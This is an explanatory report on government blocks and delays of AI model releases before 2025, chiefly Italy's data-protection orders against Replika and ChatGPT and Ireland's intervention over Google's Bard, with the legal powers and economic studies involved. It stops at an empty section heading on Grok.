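# Government blocks on releasing AI models before 2025: precedents and base rates

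## What counts as a government block on releasing a model

A government block on an AI model is an act by a public authority that delays, restricts, ends or forbids the model's release. Release means making the model available outside the organisation that developed it. Most of the models concerned are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions or write in ordinary language. The best-known product built on them is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022.

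Up to the end of 2024, no Western country required developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. Regulators did approve AI in advance inside some products, such as medical devices, but an authority that wanted to keep a chatbot off the market had to use a law written for another purpose. "Western" here means the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand. The comparison excludes China, where prior control is routine. Since August 2023, the Chinese government has required most public chatbots to go through a security assessment and registration.

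### How developers release a model

The core of a model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets through training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The forms of release differ mainly in who gets the file.

When a developer offers a model through an app, the weights stay on its servers, which receive the user's text and send back an answer. A programming interface (API) works the same way, except that another company's software sends the text, so the model can be built into products that its developer does not run. Under staged access, the developer opens the model to a small group and widens the group over time. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends beginning with a few selected business customers on a hosted interface, because the developer can then update or shut down every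 instance with little disruption if a problem appears. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a related practice, gated access, as letting identified people download part of a model, or giving vetted researchers and auditors special access. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

When people use a model through an app or a programming interface, an authority can demand that the developer cut off access, for everyone or only for users in one country, and the developer can restore it once the dispute is over. The same is true of staged access, though fewer users are affected. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody can revoke an open-weight release. An authority can still make the developer take the weights down, or press the websites that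 distribute them, the largest of which, Hugging Face, hosts over three million models (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, *Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). But copies that people have already downloaded keep working, as do modified versions made from them, so a block on open weights has to come before release to achieve much.

Developers do not always control when a model's weights become public. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by offering only a hosted version. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, as Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). After the leak, an order to suspend the hosted version would have done little to limit access to the model.

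### A scale of compulsion

Developers hold models back for reasons ranging from a binding order to their own concerns. The table lists these reasons from most to least compulsory.

| Step | What holds the model back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal order before release | An authority forbids the launch, and the developer must obey or go to court | A hypothetical case: a data protection authority examines a planned chatbot and bans it before its first day |
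| Formal order after release | An authority orders the developer to stop or restrict something already on offer | In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data in ChatGPT |
| Regulator's request | An authority asks without binding force, but could follow with an order | In June 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts |
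| Legal self-withholding | The developer keeps the model out of a market because of legal risk, and no authority has asked | In June 2024 Apple said it would hold its Apple Intelligence features back from the EU, citing the EU's digital competition rules |
| Safety self-delay | The developer fears harm or misuse | In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months |

Only the orders and the request count as government blocks. A company that withholds a model for legal reasons or delays it for safety reasons is making its own decision, though this can keep the model from the public for just as long.

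A request can have more effect than its lack of legal force suggests. It takes the authority little effort and needs no finding that the company has broken the law, and the company knows which powers the authority could use if it refuses. Outsiders also find it hard to tell a request from legal self-withholding, because regulators and companies talk in private and a company that expects an objection may hold a product back before anyone raises it. The company may also have other reasons for a delay, such as a shortage of computing power. The research organisation GovAI traced late launches by four large developers in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, but it had to infer the causes from public sources and called its attributions to regulation tentative.

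### The legal powers available before 2025

Data protection law gave governments the most direct power to block a release. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs the processing of personal data, which covers almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person, from collecting it to using it in an answer. Every EU country has a data protection authority to enforce the regulation. Article 58 allows these authorities to impose a "temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". They may also warn a company about processing that it plans, reprimand it, order it to change a practice by a set date, order it to erase data, or fine it. The company can challenge any of these measures in court. Britain kept the same powers when it left the EU.

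A ban on processing personal data under Article 58 can take a chatbot offline, even though the article does not mention AI. The Irish law firm William Fry's account of the European authorities' joint report on ChatGPT lists the stages at which the system handles data: collecting and preparing the training text, training, users' prompts, the answers, and further training on those prompts. Prompts make it hard to comply with a ban and stay online, because people type names, illnesses and family quarrels into a chatbot, often from an account in their own name, and no developer can reliably filter all of that out before the server receives it. A developer that may not process the personal data of a country's residents therefore has to stop serving them.

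Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), made clear in a case against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, that an order to stop processing data can stop a company from offering a product. Snap launched a chatbot called My AI for paying British subscribers in February 2023 and for its wider British user base in April. In *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), published on 6 October, the ICO announced a provisional finding that Snap had not adequately assessed the privacy risks before launch, particularly those to children aged 13 to 17. A final notice might require Snap to stop processing data for My AI, which, the ICO explained, "means not offering" the product to British users until Snap had carried out an adequate assessment. A preliminary notice is not yet an order, because the company can reply first.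 The ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a final notice, after Snap had redone its assessment.

For a company whose product depends on personal data, such a ban can matter more than a fine. *Cease processing orders under the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes this point by comparing an order to stop with fines of up to 4 percent of global turnover. An authority cannot impose a ban merely because a model might help someone build a weapon, since the law protects people's data and the freedoms connected with it. A ban also works poorly against open weights, because it covers the developer's processing, and someone who has downloaded a model can run it without sending the developer anything.

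In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued an opinion on what those authorities could do about a model trained on unlawfully processed data. *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), a summary by the American law firm Fox Rothschild, lists remedies ranging from a fine or a temporary limit to erasing the whole training dataset, the model, or both. Erasure must be proportionate, which depends partly on whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

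The document at issue in the Snap case was an impact assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, especially where the technology is new. The company must describe what it plans and why, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and its safeguards. If the assessment indicates a high risk that the company has not reduced, Article 36 requires it to consult the authority before it starts. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, plus six more in complex cases. It may also use any of its Article 58 powers, including a ban.

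This is the closest the GDPR comes to a review before release, but it depends heavily on the company's own judgement. A developer that considers its safeguards sufficient can launch without asking anyone, and the authority may learn of a poor assessment only once the product is in use.

Under Article 56 of the GDPR, the data protection authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on its cross-border cases and is its sole point of contact for them. Google, Meta and X all have their main EU establishments in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission normally leads on their cases. Another authority can take up a matter that substantially affects people only in its own country, if the lead authority does not claim it. In exceptional and urgent circumstances, Article 66 also lets any authority concerned impose measures on its own territory for up to three months.

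A company without an EU establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it directly. According to William Fry, OpenAI was in that position until 15 February 2024. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has lacked the EU's cooperation rules, including the urgency procedure, since 31 December 2020, and the ICO acts alone in Britain.

Governments could also intervene through export controls, which apply in advance, and consumer protection law, which mostly applies afterwards. The US Commerce Department lists goods, software and technology that need a licence before they go to certain countries or people, and sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The rules generally exclude software and technology that the owner has published for everyone, which matters a good deal for open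 weights. Under consumer protection law, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for unfair or deceptive practices, and the settlement may require the company to delete data and the algorithms it built with them.

### The EU AI Act and its dates

The EU also has a law specifically about AI, the AI Act, but no authority could have used it to stop a model in 2023 or 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and imposed no duties on model providers that year. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Act's first provisions, including some prohibitions, applied from 2 February 2025. Duties for providers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, but the Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August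 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The duties apply to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, paid or free, and the European Commission says in its questions and answers that this includes providers based outside the EU. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues describe the basic duties: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers of free open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission and reduce the risks they find, but they do not have to wait for its approval before release.

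Article 93 of the Act nevertheless allows the Commission to request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". These requests belong with formal orders because they are a way of enforcing the Act's duties, according to a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, and a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its global annual turnover. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says its first choice is technical dialogue with providers and that it keeps the stronger powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

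The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. It does not change the dates for general-purpose models or Article 93.

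### Questions for each case

The same questions apply to every case: which authority acted, what instrument it used, whether it stepped in before or after launch, what it stopped, how long the block lasted, and what ended it.

"Before launch" means before launch in the authority's own territory, even if people elsewhere have used the product for months. It is important to specify what the authority stopped, because an order may halt an app but leave the programming interface running, or halt training on certain data without affecting any product. An app and its programming interface can also launch months apart without any order. According to GovAI, the web app for Claude 3 Opus, a model from the American company Anthropic, reached the EU 71 days after the United States, while European software developers got the programming interface on the same day as Americans. GovAI also distinguishes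 delayed models from those that never arrived. Similarly, a suspension that ends in a relaunch differs from a permanent withdrawal. A block may end because the authority lifts its order after the company makes changes, a court strikes the order down, a fixed term runs out, or the company gives up the product.

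## Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT, 2023

In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered two American companies to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through their chatbots. The first order covered Replika, a companion app, and the second, eight weeks later, covered ChatGPT. Both products were already on the market. The Garante used its power under Article 58 of the GDPR to limit processing, and both companies responded by blocking Italian users.

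### Replika

Replika, an app from the American company Luka, lets people talk by text or voice to a "virtual friend" that they can set up as a friend, a romantic partner or a mentor. The order against Luka, the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), followed press reports of tests in which the app gave children replies unsuited to their age. The Garante found that Luka asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but not an age. Users who told the chatbot they were children could carry on using it. The two main app stores rated Replika for people over 17, while Luka's terms barred only children under 13 and required a parent's permission up to the age of 18. Some reviewers in the stores had complained of sexual content.

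Luka advertised Replika as a way to lift users' mood, calm their anxiety and help them manage stress. The Garante counted this against the app, reasoning that a product that affects people's moods could put fragile users at greater risk.

The remaining grounds concerned paperwork but mattered just as much legally. Luka's privacy policy left out essential information about how the company used personal data, especially children's. Without it, the Garante could not determine the legal basis for the processing. The GDPR lets a company process personal data only on one of a few legal bases, such as the person's consent or a contract with that person. A contract could not be the basis for processing children's data here, because minors in Italy lack the legal capacity to sign up for such a service.

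Luka had to stop processing the personal data of all users in Italy as soon as it received the order. The Garante included adults because Luka had no means of checking anyone's age, and because of the other breaches. The company had 20 days to report what it had done, and it risked criminal prosecution as well as a fine if it disobeyed. The Garante's president issued the order alone, under an internal rule for matters too urgent to wait for a meeting of the full panel. Such an order lapses unless the panel ratifies it at its next suitable meeting, within 30 days.

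Luka blocked access from Italy through the app and the website. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) recounts the negotiations that followed. On 31 March and again on 26 April, Luka asked the Garante to lift the order. After a hearing at the end of May, Luka offered to end sexual conversations for users in Italy and to reopen with a free version and a paid version that would include romantic but not sexual content.

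On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended the order on six conditions. Luka had to show users an updated privacy policy before they registered, ask for their age, and prevent children it rejected from immediately trying again with a different date of birth. It also had to give users an easy way to exercise their data rights, and submit plans for keeping minors out and for letting users report inappropriate replies. On 14 July Luka wrote that it had met all six conditions, but it still referred to the service's reopening as a future event, so Replika was still closed to Italian users more than five months after the order.

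The investigation continued for almost two more years, and in April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that on the day of the order Luka had identified no legal basis for its data processing, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages. It also found that the age checks Luka had since added were still deficient. The press release about the fine, the Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025), describes the 2023 measure as a block on the app, although the order mentions only data. In the same release, the Garante announced a second investigation, into how Luka had trained the underlying model. Luka has challenged the fine in court.

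Luka had also told the Garante in May 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch regulator the lead authority. The Garante decided the case itself, but the same argument later became decisive in the ChatGPT case.

### The order against ChatGPT

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview" to collect feedback from a wide range of users, according to the company's later account to the Rome court that heard its appeal (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It added a paid subscription, ChatGPT Plus, on 1 February 2023. The service had been public for four months when the Garante intervened on 30 March.

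The immediate cause was a bug on 20 March that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations instead of their own, according to the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI confirmed the bug and said other users might also have seen some subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. The Garante learned of this from the press and opened an investigation on its own initiative.

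Ten days after the bug, the Garante's president signed an urgent order, again without waiting for the full panel. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), an Italian news agency's report from the following day, described it as a stop to ChatGPT until the service complied with privacy law. The lawyers Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, set out the four grounds:

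- OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with that data.
- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, which conflicts with the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.
- OpenAI's terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, but nothing checked users' ages.

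The data breach explains why the Garante started looking at ChatGPT in March, but it is not one of the four grounds. All four had applied since the launch, so the Garante could have raised them in December 2022. OpenAI later submitted its impact assessment, which the GDPR requires in advance. The first draft was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch, and the completed version was dated 19 May.

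The order took effect when OpenAI received it and temporarily limited all processing through ChatGPT of data about people in Italy. It did not require OpenAI to withdraw the chatbot, and it did not restrict the underlying models as such. OpenAI blocked Italian users because it could not run the service for them without processing their data. Other companies' products built on OpenAI's technology stayed available, including GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant.

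### The conditions and ChatGPT's return

OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April to offer a meeting, and its senior managers spoke to the Garante's panel by video on 5 April. In letters of 6 and 7 April, OpenAI proposed to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the order. The panel ratified the order on 8 April, but on 11 April it set out how OpenAI could end it. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine conditions, and the order would cease to apply as soon as OpenAI met the first seven. The responses in the table come from OpenAI's letters, as the Garante summarised them in its 2024 decision.

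| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A notice explaining how OpenAI uses personal data for training, including data about people who do not use ChatGPT | 30 April | A new privacy policy and help page |
| 2. A tool for objecting to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | An online form for objections and deletion, open to users across Europe |
| 3. A tool for correcting false information about a person, or deleting it where correction is impossible | 30 April | Research on correction still under way; requests by form or email |
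| 4. A link to the notice before registration, and at the next login for existing users | 30 April | Links on the home, login and registration pages, and a pop-up window for existing users |
| 5. Consent or legitimate interest, not contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Legitimate interest |
| 6. A tool for users to object to training on their own data | 30 April | An opt-out form |
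| 7. An age gate that excludes minors by their stated age | 30 April | A ban on under-13s; users aged 13 to 17 confirm that a parent has agreed |
| 8. Age verification that goes beyond asking | Plan by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Five options in May; a contract with the verification company Yoti in September |
| 9. An information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | A newspaper interview and advertisements, without prior agreement |

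Under the fifth condition, OpenAI could not use a contract as its legal basis for processing personal data, but it could choose between consent and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows a company to process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned, though they may object. The Garante reserved the right to examine OpenAI's choice later. OpenAI therefore did not have to retrain its models or remove anyone's data from the training set before it could return.

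In a press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante Privacy said that once OpenAI had met its conditions, the urgency would be gone and Italians could use ChatGPT again. On 28 April OpenAI wrote that it had met the first seven conditions, and it reopened the service the same day, after a block of about four weeks. The company said it was "excited to welcome" its Italian users back (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*).

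OpenAI's response did not match the conditions exactly. It still had no reliable way to correct false statements about people, and its age gate admitted teenagers who said a parent had agreed, although the seventh condition excluded all minors. The Garante still let the service return. It presumably accepted that correction was an unsolved technical problem, which the third condition had allowed for, and that the eighth condition would let minors in with parental consent anyway.

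After ChatGPT returned, the Garante and OpenAI argued mostly about the information campaign. On 15 May the newspaper *La Repubblica* carried an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and OpenAI placed advertisements in that paper and in *La Stampa*. Three days later the Garante objected strongly, because nobody had agreed the content with it. OpenAI then offered messages on radio and television, but the Garante judged the plans unlikely to reach enough people and refused to lend its logo. Because ChatGPT was already back online, the Garante's main remaining threats were a new order or a fine.

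Italy's order prompted other European authorities to investigate. The European Data Protection Board set up a ChatGPT task force in April 2023 to coordinate their work. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened cases that spring. The task force's May 2024 report contained only preliminary views. By March 2026, no authority outside Italy had published a final decision covering the months around ChatGPT's launch.

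The Forum's article credits the Garante with the changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT in April 2023, though it is otherwise sceptical about enforcement in this field. Within weeks of the order, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks, and some of these reached users well beyond Italy. The article argues that OpenAI would not have done this voluntarily, which is plausible because it had run the service for four months without these measures.

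### What the ban did to programmers and companies

The ban also gave economists a natural experiment, because ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy almost overnight but stayed available in neighbouring countries. The main studies use a difference-in-differences design. They compare the change in Italy over a few days with the change elsewhere over the same days, which cancels out anything that affected all the countries equally.

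Kreitmeir and Raschky had a first result within three weeks of the ChatGPT ban, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They followed about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Their preferred measure was whether a user had published a release, a finished version of a program for others to download. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the chance of a release fell by about 50 percent over the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

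Only about 2.4 percent of these users published a release on a given day, so the drop was 1.2 percentage points. Their activity showed no significant change on three broader measures, and users without a listed organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

The later version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaces the first and does not reproduce its headline finding. Kreitmeir and Raschky used a larger sample of more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and compared Monday to Thursday just before the ban with the same weekdays after it. They now recorded whether a user had produced any output on a given day. The ban had no significant effect on output overall, although Italians closed somewhat fewer "issues", the bugs and tasks listed for a project. But less experienced users, those who had joined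 GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10 percent more likely to produce something over the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code may have wasted more of beginners' time than it saved, though they allow that the chatbot may have been a distraction. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of software developers, reports the opposite result, an immediate 8.7 percent fall in Italian users' productivity. The studies measure output differently, but results this far apart make it hard to claim that the ban did either serious harm or much good to Italian programming. Four working days just before Easter are also a short period for judging a new tool. Many programmers could still use GitHub Copilot. Kreitmeir and Raschky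 name Google's chatbot Bard as another substitute, although Google had not yet launched it in the EU.

The evidence that people got around the ban is more consistent. A virtual private network, or VPN, makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) estimated Italy's normal interest in VPNs from patterns in other EU countries. Google searches about VPNs were about 52 percentage points above that level on a normalised scale on the first working day of the ban, and averaged about 21 points above it over the working week. The number of people in Italy using bridges, the harder-to-detect entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by about 9 percent over the same week. Neither measure counts the people who reached ChatGPT this way. *Beyond Code* also found a rise in VPN searches that ended when the ban did, and notes that users who evaded the ban would make the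 ban's measured effect look smaller.

Stock market data suggest a larger effect. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during the ban, Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9 percent. A summary of the working paper by the asset manager Mirova, published under the same title, describes comparisons with matched companies elsewhere in Europe. The gap seems too large to result only from losing access for four weeks to a chatbot that most companies had just begun to try. Investors may have been pricing in the possibility of a longer ban or wider restrictions on AI in Italy, in which case the figure reflects fear of regulation more than lost work.

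In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues also found a more direct effect on financial analysts. Using software that detects AI-written text, they found that analysts in Italy relied less on AI during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts. This comparison is more convincing because both groups covered the same companies and only the analysts in Italy had lost access to ChatGPT.

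### The fine and its annulment

The Garante's investigation continued after ChatGPT's return. In January 2024 the authority notified OpenAI of the alleged violations, and on 2 November 2024 it fined the company €15 million, a decision it announced on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 data breach to the authority, had started training without first identifying a legal basis, had not informed people adequately, had no age verification, and had not carried out the information campaign the Garante had ordered. The Garante also required OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

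OpenAI asked the court in Rome to annul the decision. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision entirely. It based the annulment on only the first of OpenAI's ten arguments, that the Garante was no longer the right authority to decide the case.

The dispute arose because OpenAI gained a lead authority in the EU while the case was under way. OpenAI had created an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the urgent order, but the Irish Data Protection Commission did not recognise it as the company's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. From then on, the Irish regulator was the lead authority for OpenAI's cross-border cases. The Garante imposed its fine more than eight months later.

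The Garante argued that the date of a breach should decide which authority was competent. It had passed breaches that were still continuing to Ireland and kept those that OpenAI had completed before February 2024. The court rejected this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which says that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company sets up its main EU establishment before a final decision. The opinion deals "mainly" with continuing breaches, but the court took that word to imply that it could cover others too. The court also raised a practical objection that, under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the substance of each breach before knowing whether the authority had been entitled to examine it. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

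The judgment does not clear OpenAI, because the judge did not consider whether the company had a legal basis for training ChatGPT or should have checked users' ages. Two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, emphasise this point in an analysis reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. In its commentary *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations.

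The day after the ruling, the Garante said it could not yet decide whether to appeal because it had not seen the court's reasons, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The full reasons became available on 28 May 2026. ADVANT Nctm's commentary of 17 June mentions no appeal and describes the Italian chapter as closed "for now".

### National powers after the judgment

The urgent order of March 2023 and the conditions of April were not overturned. OpenAI's court case concerned only the November 2024 decision, which imposed a fine and ordered a new campaign, but the court's reasoning gives some support to the earlier measures. In March 2023 OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU, so each national authority could act on its own territory, and the court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the sanctions case as late as January 2024. No court has ruled on whether the four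 grounds justified an emergency limit. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy by negotiating, which was much quicker than suing. The order is good evidence of what an authority can achieve in practice, but much weaker evidence of what the GDPR requires from a chatbot's developer.

The judgment matters more for future cases, because an authority such as the Garante can normally act alone against a developer with a recognised base in another EU country only under the GDPR's three-month urgency procedure. The court mentioned this exception but found that it did not apply to the fine. In principle, an authority could use the procedure for an order as short as the one against ChatGPT, if it could show that the matter was urgent. For a lasting ban or a fine, it would normally have to work through the lead authority. ADVANT Nctm therefore calls the choice of EU base, and how quickly a company gets it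 recognised, a strategic tool for managing risk.

A developer without such a base can still face action from every national authority at the same time. The Garante used the same power again in January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had reached millions of downloads within days. In its account of that year's work, the Garante says it limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies that run the service (Garante Privacy, 2026).

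DeepSeek did not reach a quick settlement. The Cross-Border Data Forum attributes its exclusion from the Italian market to a failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. In March 2026, more than a year after the order, the Forum described the ban as continuing. ChatGPT had returned within a month because OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian users and changed the service to do so. The order against DeepSeek also blocks access less completely than the one against ChatGPT did, since DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models and people in Italy can still download and run them.

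## Ireland's interventions over Google's Bard and X's Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for both Google and X, and has tried to delay an AI launch by each. In June 2023 the DPC questioned Google about Bard, a chatbot that Google planned to launch in the EU that week, and Google postponed the launch by about four weeks. In July 2024 the DPC asked X, formerly Twitter, to stop training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts. X refused and, according to the DPC, also refused to delay the next version of Grok. The DPC went to court and got X to give up the data, but the new version still came out that August.

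### Bard's late arrival in the EU

Google unveiled Bard in February 2023 as a rival to ChatGPT and opened it to users in the United States and Britain in March. The wider launch followed on 10 May, according to VPNOverview. That month Google dropped the waiting list and moved Bard to a newer language model, PaLM 2. By June Bard was available in more than 180 countries and territories, but not in the EU. The likely reason, according to Silicon Republic, was the EU's stricter privacy law.

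In late May, Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it would release Bard in the EU by mid-June, according to the DPC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). That left the DPC two or three weeks, compared with the eight weeks an authority gets in a formal consultation under the GDPR.

On 13 June the DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, announced that Bard would not launch that week as planned. He said the DPC had not received a detailed briefing or seen an impact assessment or any supporting documents. It had asked for these urgently and had sent Google further questions. RTÉ's *Data Protection Commission delays rollout of Google's 'Bard' AI tool* also reports Doyle saying that the DPC would share the answers with the other European authorities.

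Bard opened in the EU on 13 July 2023. The length of the delay depends on the starting point.

| Starting point | Date in 2023 | Time until the EU launch |
|---|---|---|
| Opening in the United States and Britain | March | Nearly four months |
| Wider international launch | 10 May | 64 days |
| Planned EU launch | Week of 12 June | About four weeks |

The DPC's intervention can explain only the last four weeks of Bard's delay in the EU. Google had already kept Bard out of the EU for three months before the planned launch, and there is no sign that any authority had asked it to. If privacy law was the reason, those months count as legal self-withholding.

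### What Google changed

The DPC's annual report lists the changes that Google made before the launch:

- notices inside the product explaining how Google uses data
- an updated privacy notice on its own web page
- a more prominent warning
- more educational material about Bard and the technology behind it

Users also got more control over their conversations. They could stop Google from reviewing them to improve Bard (The Irish Times, 2023) and decide whether Google saved or deleted them (Akin, *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard*, 2023). By default, Google kept a user's activity for up to 18 months, which the user could reduce to three months (CPO Magazine).

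These changes resemble those OpenAI had made in Italy that April, but were narrower. The DPC's list includes nothing about the model, the personal data in its training text or the ages of its users.

Google also agreed to review Bard after three months in the EU and report to the DPC. The launch did not mean that the DPC had approved Bard. The DPC later recommended further changes to the information for users and to how long Google kept their data, and it was still reviewing Google's documents when it wrote its annual report for 2023. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says that the DPC talks to companies before they launch products without giving any of them "carte blanche or advance approval".

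### Block or postponement?

The DPC published no order against Bard, and its own accounts of the case do not mention one. The Business Post's *EU launch of Google's AI tool delayed by Irish regulator* reported that the DPC had "blocked" Google's plans, while Clark (2023), in *Google delays Bard AI tool rollout in EU*, wrote that Google had paused the rollout after the DPC intervened. The DPC's description matched Clark's, with Doyle saying in July that it had sent Google a detailed set of questions and that "Google paused the launch".

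The DPC's accounts also differ on what it had seen. In June, it said it had no documents. In its annual report, it says it reviewed the documents Google provided, found that they lacked information, and questioned how thorough Google's assessments were. Both accounts can be true if Google sent the documents after the June statement, in which case the DPC first objected that documents were missing and later objected to what they contained. CPO Magazine reports that Google eventually gave regulators an impact assessment, which it has not made public.

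Bard would probably have launched in June if the DPC had said nothing. Google had told the DPC which week it planned to launch, and the news of the delay came from the DPC. In its report on 2023, the DPC credits its technology supervision team with "the postponement or revision of four scheduled internet platform projects" that year. It does not name the four, but Bard fits the description. Such results were rare compared with the 391 supervisory engagements that the DPC counted with multinational technology companies in 2023, though many of these probably had nothing to do with a launch.

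The DPC's questions delayed Bard's EU launch by at most four weeks, and possibly less, because Google may have had other reasons to wait. In *Bard's latest update*, Krawczyk and Subramanya (2023) wrote that Google had "proactively engaged" with privacy regulators, and they did not mention a delay. They announced that Bard was opening in the EU and Brazil on the same day and would now work in more than 40 languages, including German and Spanish. Google may have waited until the new languages were ready. The DPC has no authority in Brazil, but Google may have held Bard back there for similar legal reasons, since Brazil's data protection law follows the GDPR closely (Fortune, 2023).

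The Bard case fits best as a regulator's request, because the DPC could have followed its questions with an order and Google could hardly have launched that week without answering them. However, in its published statements the DPC described urgent questions and never an explicit request to wait. A count of formal orders alone would therefore exclude Bard.

Two days after the DPC's statement, Britain's data protection authority, the ICO, asked Google for much the same documents, with no visible effect on the service. In a letter of 15 June, the ICO (2023) requested any impact assessments for Bard or PaLM 2, the sources of personal data in the training set, and details of how Google filtered personal data out of the answers. It set a deadline of 6 July and warned that it might otherwise issue an information notice, which it is an offence to ignore. Bard had been available in Britain since March,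 so the ICO had no launch to delay, and withdrawing the service would have required a much stronger measure.

### The inquiry into PaLM 2

Fifteen months later, on 12 September 2024, the DPC returned to the missing assessment and opened a formal inquiry into PaLM 2, the model that had powered Bard when it reached the EU. The inquiry concerns whether Google met any duty it had to carry out an impact assessment before it processed Europeans' personal data to develop the model (Data Protection Commission, 2024). It covers the model's training, an earlier stage than the chatbot launch the DPC had asked about in June 2023.

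In October 2024, Google replied to the first questions from the Data Protection Commission (DPC), which was still gathering information at the end of that year. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not list the PaLM 2 inquiry among the large cross-border inquiries that ended or reached a key stage in 2025. The inquiry could still end in a fine or an order, but it has not kept any product from users. When the inquiry opened, PaLM 2 had been in public use for 16 months and Google had already moved its chatbot to newer models.

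### How the dispute over Grok began

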